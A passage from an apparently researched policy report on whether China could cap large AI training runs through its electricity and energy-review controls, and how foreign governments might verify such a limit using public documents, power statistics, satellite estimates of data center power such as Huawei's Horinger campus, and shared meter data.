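The second case involved AI chips directly. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the NDRC had asked companies to use energy-efficient chips in new and expanded data centers. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export controls, didn't meet the standard. Quartz reported that the commission had advised companies such as Alibaba and Tencent not to buy it.

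Strict enforcement would have shut Nvidia's main product for China out of new data centers. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $17.1 billion of the company's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, or about 13%. Nvidia sought a meeting with the NDRC's chairman and worked on a version of the chip that would comply. The modified chip would have been slower and so less competitive, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing’s New Green Rules* (2025).

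The rule had little effect at first. Officials didn't enforce it strictly, and H20 sales continued. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their orders because DeepSeek's models had raised demand for AI computing. The rule also didn't cover existing data centers, so some companies replaced old chips there with H20s.

It's also unclear how the NDRC could have applied the standard evenly. If Chinese chips are less efficient than the H20, as the Financial Times later reported, a neutral test that excluded the H20 should have excluded them too. Either the standard measured something other than computing per watt, or officials mainly wanted to move buyers toward Chinese suppliers.

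The rule failed to keep out even one chip, because buyers wanted the H20 and officials weren't ready to make them go without it.

Beijing later turned to direct orders. In September 2025 it banned certain Nvidia chips, and in November Reuters reported a ban on foreign AI chips in new data center projects that had received any state money, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under license. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. When the government was serious about excluding a chip, it regulated the chip directly rather than through its electricity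 use.

### Cheap power for Chinese chips

Companies that switched to domestic chips because of the ban on Nvidia chips needed more electricity. Local governments responded in 2025 with subsidies that cut the energy bills of some of the largest data centers by up to half. Data centers that used foreign chips didn't qualify. Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy* names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, all national hubs, as places that offered the subsidies.

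A subsidy of half the bill is about enough to cancel out the disadvantage of Chinese chips. If they use 43% to 100% more energy per operation than the H20, the electricity for a given amount of computing costs 1.43 to 2 times as much. At half price, it costs between 0.72 times as much and exactly the same:

1.43 × 0.5 = 0.72

2 × 0.5 = 1

For a 100 MW site at 0.4 yuan per kWh, the full subsidy would be worth about 175 million yuan ($25 million) a year. That is a lot for a local government to give up, but provinces were competing for data centers, and the policy also helped them meet a national goal. It's hard to separate the effect of the subsidies from that of the bans, because the bans left companies little choice about switching while the cheap power made switching less expensive.

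The subsidies encourage companies to use more electricity, but they also link its price to the chips in the servers. Officials presumably have to check which chips a site uses to decide whether it qualifies, and the energy review doesn't clearly require companies to report that. A government that can subsidize power for one kind of chip could also charge more for power used by another, or require a license for sites with more than a certain number of chips.

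### Why energy planners want more AI

Energy planners had good reason to want cryptocurrency miners gone in 2021, but in 2026 they are trying to attract AI computing. On May 9 the government released an action plan on AI and energy, under which it will coordinate where computing hubs are built with large wind and solar bases. Pilot projects will give AI sites of around 1 GW their own energy systems, according to China Policy. Later that month the NDRC and NEA gave computing facilities priority in new rules for direct green-power connections.

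The action plan does include a way to influence computing through electricity prices. Officials want data centers to use more power when it is cheap and clean and less when it is scarce, and to pay extra if they need a steady supply. This would affect when and where companies train models, but not how large the models can be.

Even that influence is weak so far. Wang Chunhui of Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications points out that storage, direct connections and market trading all raise upfront costs, and local governments haven't yet set clear rules on how flexible data centers will recover them. Yue Hao, the State Grid engineer who doubts that flexibility pays, cites an Amazon estimate that one minute of interruption costs $5 million.

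Computing also helps Beijing with its surplus of renewable power. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the largest data center clusters are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar power. The previous energy plan listed data centers as infrastructure, while the 2026–2030 plan treats computing as a source of electricity demand to connect to clean power. Ma argues that Beijing wants computing to absorb clean energy at home, partly because China's clean energy exports are causing resentment abroad. In March 2026 alone, China exported 68 GW of solar panels.

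Training fits this purpose better than inference because it is easier to move, so a cap on large training runs would remove some of the demand planners are counting on in the west.

Chinese companies also spend less on AI infrastructure. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the leading US technology companies spent about eight times as much as the four largest Chinese ones. One possible reason is that Chinese companies rely heavily on state-backed data centers. If so, Beijing could restrict training in many of those centers by instructing their owners, without controlling the power supply.

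### Local officials and central power

Provincial and city officials control most of the approvals that a limit on AI training would depend on, and they want the investment. Before 2021, some of them gave cryptocurrency miners tax breaks and cheap power, often because the miners called their sites blockchain data centers. Officials in the same kinds of places now offer discounts to AI companies.

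Beijing can change local officials' behavior when it cares enough. At a November 10, 2021 meeting on monitoring cryptocurrency mines, the NDRC ordered local governments to take responsibility for cleaning up the industry and to deal strictly with state-owned organizations involved in it, according to Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining*. That same week, the Party's disciplinary body announced that it had expelled Xiao Yi, a former provincial official in Jiangxi. BNN Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021) reports that he was accused of supporting mining companies against government policy and taking bribes, among other things. Other officials could see that a mine now put their careers at risk. Provinces had reacted just as strongly to energy targets earlier that autumn, when some cut power to factories.

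These examples show that Beijing can make the provinces comply, but in each case it was enforcing something it already wanted. Mining had no powerful supporters in the central government, whereas AI is a national priority. To limit AI training, central leaders would have to give up some of their own goals for growth, clean energy and competition with the United States, and then enforce the limit on officials who had been told for years to build more.

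Chinese leaders' priorities could shift. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes policy moving between control and growth as leaders' confidence in China's technology and economy changes. On that account, restrictions are more likely when leaders feel secure, and at the moment they are trying to catch up. A serious accident or a threat to the Party's control of information might also change their minds. If information control were the concern, though, they would probably restrict what models may say before restricting how companies train them.

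Chinese officials have pushed back against calls to slow down AI. In the Carnegie article *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang find that Chinese technology and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, are skeptical of a slowdown but haven't rejected it. That leaves some room for an agreement, but there is little pressure for one from inside China.

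If leaders decided to restrict AI training, the mining ban would be a useful model. The NDRC could put unlicensed training above a given size in its "restricted" or "eliminated" category, and grid companies could refuse to supply sites that broke the rule. Operators would sign pledges, and local officials would answer for violations. In 2021, open mining had nearly disappeared about three months after the national announcement. A limit on AI would probably take longer to design, since officials would first have to define which runs it covered.

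### What China and the United States have agreed

An international agreement is one of the more plausible reasons for China to limit AI training, and China and the United States have been talking about AI. Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

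On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Such assessments take place after training, so an electricity limit would not be the natural way to enforce them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

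Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump listed "super intelligence," the administration's preferred term for AI, among the areas for more cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan, but it covers the relationship as a whole. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

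The next day, Bessent reported the most specific AI commitment, saying both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account doesn't include this. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment would work. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could honor it and still train models of any size.

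None of these statements limits training. They don't include a FLOP limit, a cap on data center size or a promise to report large runs, and "human control" is too vague to convert into a power limit, so Chinese grid companies and energy reviewers have no agreed figure to enforce.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides still disagree about AI chips and export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent also said that American AI labs need to keep their lead, which gives the Chinese government little reason to limit its own training first.

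## Could other governments see the controls being used?

If China limited AI training through its electricity controls, other governments would want to check that the limit exists, that known sites obey it, and that no large site falls outside it. They could read any rule Beijing published and estimate from satellite images how much power a large known site can draw. From outside China, they could not confirm that a site was keeping to a yearly energy limit or rule out a hidden site big enough for a large training run. They would also struggle to tell a limit on AI from an ordinary shortage of grid capacity.

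### Public evidence that a limit exists

China publishes many of its energy rules, including drafts, and it also published its 2021 notice against cryptocurrency mining. A limit on AI training would probably produce similar documents, because reviewers in every province and staff at the grid companies would have to apply it.

Chinese officials don't always publish their restrictions on computing. Outsiders learned of the H20 efficiency standard and the ban on foreign chips from press reports. A secret limit on training would probably leak as well, since many companies would lose money from it. But leaks tend to be vague, and a foreign government would need to know exactly what size of training run the limit covered.

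Outsiders can learn a little more from inspection lists. Beijing's Development and Reform Commission published the results of its random checks on energy reviews for the last quarter of 2025. The list names 32 projects and the company responsible for each, with the date, method and result of the check. At least 12 of the projects are computing centers, including the second phase of a computing park in Fangshan district and an AI computing center in Shijingshan. Inspectors did all 32 checks online, ten of them on December 2. They found one violation, at a vaccine research center belonging to the drugmaker Sinovac, but the list doesn't include any details about it.

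A foreign analyst could use the list to find computing projects, but the list has no figures for power or approved energy use. If a data center had exceeded an energy limit, its entry might look the same as the vaccine center's, showing a violation found and a correction under way.

Investment approvals and tenders contain more detail. In July 2025 Bloomberg used them and company filings to investigate data centers planned for the Xinjiang desert. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* describes about 30 sites meant to hold more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that US rules barred China from buying. Bloomberg also confirmed a construction site outside the town of Yiwu. Most of the capacity would be in one state-backed compound, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

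With the power figures from the earlier example, 115,000 chips would draw about 193 MW. Working as one cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Reporters therefore found a potentially major training site in public documents before the developers had finished it. But the documents describe only what the developers hoped to install. US officials doubted that China could obtain that many banned chips, and Nvidia argued that data centers built with smuggled products don't work well at scale.

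Company announcements need the same caution. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Foreign analysts visited in September, and their report, *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026), describes a plan for up to 800 MW of computing equipment. The developer had delivered a first phase of 120 MW, and the rest was still under construction. Cooling and other overhead can't explain the whole gap between 800 MW and 2 GW, so the two figures probably cover different stages of the project.

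Analysts can still learn from following many projects at once. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), from a US intelligence company and a US think tank, cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. The projects it identifies would have about seven times the computing capacity that the government aimed to reach by 2025. If approvals for the largest AI sites suddenly stopped appearing in every province, researchers with a database like this would notice, but they would have to work out whether officials had stopped approving the sites or only stopped publishing the approvals.

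### What electricity statistics can show

A cap on all computing would eventually slow the growth in the NEA's monthly electricity figures, but a single large run would barely affect them. The agency's "internet data services" category averaged about 8.9 TWh a month in the first ten months of 2026. The example run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 40 GWh in a month, less than 0.5% of that average.

City figures would be more useful. The same run would have added about 13% to the electricity that Shenzhen's data centers used from May 1 to 27. But a company could hide the increase by cutting back other work, and outsiders can track a city's use only while officials keep releasing the figures.

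The national figures aren't a very stable baseline either, since officials seem to have changed what they count at least once. If Beijing changed the definition again or stopped publishing the monthly category, foreign governments would lose their main public measure of the sector. They might suspect officials of hiding something but couldn't prove it.

Economists have long used electricity data to check other Chinese statistics. Wasil and colleagues point to research that compared China's reported GDP growth with its energy use and suggested that officials had exaggerated the growth. To check electricity figures for data centers in the same way, a foreign government would need a measure that doesn't depend on Chinese officials, most obviously satellite images.

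### Estimating a site's power from space

A data center turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and at a large site the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts use these images to distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of rows of cooling units, backup generators and a nearby substation. Substations are harder to recognize in China, because builders often put them inside a rectangular building with only the cables visible.

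The analysts then count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

power for computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

power for the whole site = power for computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is the ratio of the site's maximum power to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

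At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW. Estimates are usually less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though it tested its model on some of the same sites it had used to adjust it. In principle, the actual cooling capacity can be twice the estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

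Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Aerial and satellite images work best when a public document sets a limit on something visible. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how an aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines in 2025 at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI then began removing the extra turbines. A Chinese limit on the number of cooling units or buildings would be just as easy to check from above, but existing Chinese energy approvals cover annual energy use, which photographs cannot show.

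Thermal images add evidence that equipment is running, but they don't show what it is computing. SatVu, a British thermal imaging satellite company, has released an image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The site uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. An AI data center with the same cooling equipment would probably look much the same.

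### The Horinger estimate

The best worked example in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye studied in November 2026. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The analysts excluded the northern zone because it has few cooling towers, so its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, which they estimated could support 286 MW of computing equipment.

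Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes the picture. Three buildings showed such signs, and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts their combined computing power at 170 MW. For the fourth, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement that the building had completed its acceptance filing around September 23. It allowed three more months for installing servers and expects the building to open in late December.

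| Date | Evidence | Estimated power of computing equipment in use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Fans moving at the first building | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Fans moving and cars parked at a second building | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Fans moving at a third building | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Local filing for a fourth building, plus three months | 216 MW, forecast |

Estimating computing capacity from power is less certain, because the chips are indoors. The analysts assumed that Huawei filled each building with whatever chips it had been selling about four months earlier, and allowed for some empty racks based on a reported occupancy rate of about 76% in the area. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, which together make up the estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. The top of the plausible range for computing is almost four times the bottom, whereas the power estimate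 is usually within a factor of 1.4.

A foreign government could therefore check a limit in megawatts more easily than one in FLOP. Suppose Beijing announced that the campus could draw no more than 100 MW in total. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the estimate for the three working buildings is about 204 MW, with a likely range of 146 to 286 MW. Even the low end is above the limit, so a foreign government would have strong grounds for a complaint. If the limit were 200 MW, the images couldn't show whether the campus had exceeded it.

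Beijing could answer a complaint about the 100 MW limit by saying that the campus was running at half power. The number of cooling towers shows how much power a site could use, and moving fans show only that some equipment is running. Photographs are also infrequent. Epoch AI's published timeline for Horinger has no entries between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026, a gap of almost nine months, which is much longer than the 100-day example run. A government with its own satellites could take images far more often, but it would still have to estimate a year's energy use from separate images.

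### Large sites that nobody has declared

Horinger has a small share of China's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of the national total, one based on chip counts and the other on estimated demand for computing. Both are roughly 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Together, the three would have only about a tenth of the total.

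Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the sites in it are in the United States. Some of the remaining capacity is in smaller sites that researchers could find with more work. Chinese sites are harder to investigate because local permits, which American analysts often find online, may not be available.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, or around 10,000 H100s, unless someone is hiding them. They rely on a test in which image-recognition software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. At around 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, it fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to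 find smaller sites.

A site at the 10,000-chip threshold would take about 11 months to perform 10^26 FLOP, so an ordinary site too small for satellites to find reliably wouldn't be much of a problem on its own. But ten sites at the threshold could finish in about a month if the developer managed to train one model across all of them.

Deliberate hiding is a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they don't rule it out, and such a site could finish the run in about a month. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a data center, including building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, and placing it inside a power plant. A data center in a power plant might not appear in the grid company's customer records.

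Foreign governments could also look for chips that don't appear at any known site. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That difference would fill about 40 clusters of the size in the example, so chip counts are currently too uncertain to prove that no chips are missing.

Foreign governments can't search China's grid data for unexplained loads, as Chinese officials could. Wasil and colleagues suggest that foreign governments could get grid data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. Even with that information, a steady 10 MW load could belong to a chemical plant or large hospital. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats satellite and infrared images mainly as a way to choose sites for inspection. It also suggests comparing a data center with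 its declared design, as nuclear inspectors do with buildings, to check for hidden rooms full of chips. Both kinds of inspection would require China's consent.

### Why a refused connection is hard to interpret

If a company plans a 500 MW AI campus and never gets a grid connection, the undeveloped site would look the same from outside whatever the reason. Officials may have decided that the campus could train too large a model, but the local substation may also be full, or the province may be close to its carbon target.

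Construction records in other countries have the same weakness. Epoch AI found that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025. The images showed that work had stopped but not why.

An outsider would have a better chance with many cases, because different causes should produce different patterns:

| Why large AI sites aren't getting built or used | Pattern an outsider might find |
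|---|---|
| Shortage of grid capacity | Other large users in the area also wait, and planners add a substation |
| Carbon targets | Officials hold up coal-powered projects in several industries but accept data centers with new wind or solar power |
| Weak demand for computing | Nearby data centers remain half empty |
| Shortage of AI chips | Developers finish buildings but install little cooling equipment or leave them idle |
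| Limit on AI training | The largest AI sites stop even where power is plentiful, while other data centers go ahead |

Looking for these patterns would take time, and they may have more than one cause. Refused projects also leave fewer traces than approved ones, because they produce no tenders, construction sites or cooling towers. A company may withdraw quietly if local officials warn it that its application will fail.

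An observer looking for signs of restraint could easily misread Horinger. The campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye attribute the gap to US export controls, which have left Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's in performance and efficiency, and they describe China's energy as abundant. If Beijing had instead secretly capped its largest campuses, they might look much the same.

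If Beijing restrained AI training through unpublished instructions, the United States might carry on as before without recognizing the restraint. Beijing could also present ordinary grid delays as a limit on AI and ask for something in return. American negotiators would have good reason to demand evidence whether or not the restraint was real.

Outsiders could follow China's ban on Bitcoin mining using data from Bitcoin's public network, though even that data probably missed some of the mining that continued. AI training has no comparable public network.

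### What Beijing could share

Beijing could remove much of the uncertainty by explaining its decisions and sharing readings from the grid companies' meters.

| What Beijing could share | What other governments would learn | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the limit | What size of site or training run it covers | Very little |
| Refused applications, with reasons | Whether officials are applying the limit | Companies' plans and weak points in the grid |
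| Monthly electricity use at each large AI site | Whether declared sites stay within an energy limit | How busy each company is |
| Visits and jointly sealed meters | Whether the readings are genuine | The layout and equipment of the site |

The reasons officials gave for refusals would do the most to reduce the ambiguity, and outsiders could check some of them. If officials blamed a full substation, they could show the grid company's supply plan for the area and the opening date of a new substation. If they cited a carbon target, other polluting projects in the province should have faced similar trouble.

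Monthly totals would be enough to check a limit on energy use. If a 100 MW site that normally runs at 44 MW added the 56 MW example run, its monthly electricity use would rise from about 32 GWh to 73 GWh and stay there for three months. Readings every 15 minutes would show more precisely when the run started, but they would also reveal the business's daily routine to outsiders. Neither kind of reading would show that the work was training.

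Other governments could compare the reported electricity totals with satellite images. If Beijing reported 20 GWh for Horinger in one month, that would mean an average draw of about 27 MW. The figure would look doubtful if the images showed fans moving at all three buildings on every date a satellite passed over. The images couldn't prove it false, so foreign inspectors would still want to see the meter.

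Such a system would require far more openness than sharing statistics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would prohibit large training runs, provides for measuring power, heat and network traffic at declared groups of chips. At sites that matter to national security, it would rely more on automated equipment and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and Thiergart warn that a site's work would probably be difficult to classify from its power use if a government were trying to cheat. Temporary access to the company's code would help, because verifiers could record what known jobs look like.

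China would have several reasons to refuse to share detailed electricity data. Meter readings can show when a weapons plant increases production, and a detailed list of substations and their loads would help an enemy choose targets. Regional data would also make it easier for foreign economists to question China's growth figures. Beijing would be least willing to list its classified data centers, which are exempt from energy review and which other governments would most want included.

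A small data exchange could avoid some of these problems. Beijing could start with the 42 clusters in the 10,000-chip class and release monthly electricity totals a few months late through a joint technical body. If each cluster had exactly 10,000 of the example's chips, the 42 would use about 6 TWh a year, less than 4% of what China's computing centers used in 2025. Other governments would learn little about the rest of the grid from these readings, but they also couldn't use them to rule out other large clusters.

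China would almost certainly ask the United States for the same data. The US government might find that harder to supply, because many separate utilities serve American data centers and some developers are building their own gas plants. Some of the readings would have to come from the companies.
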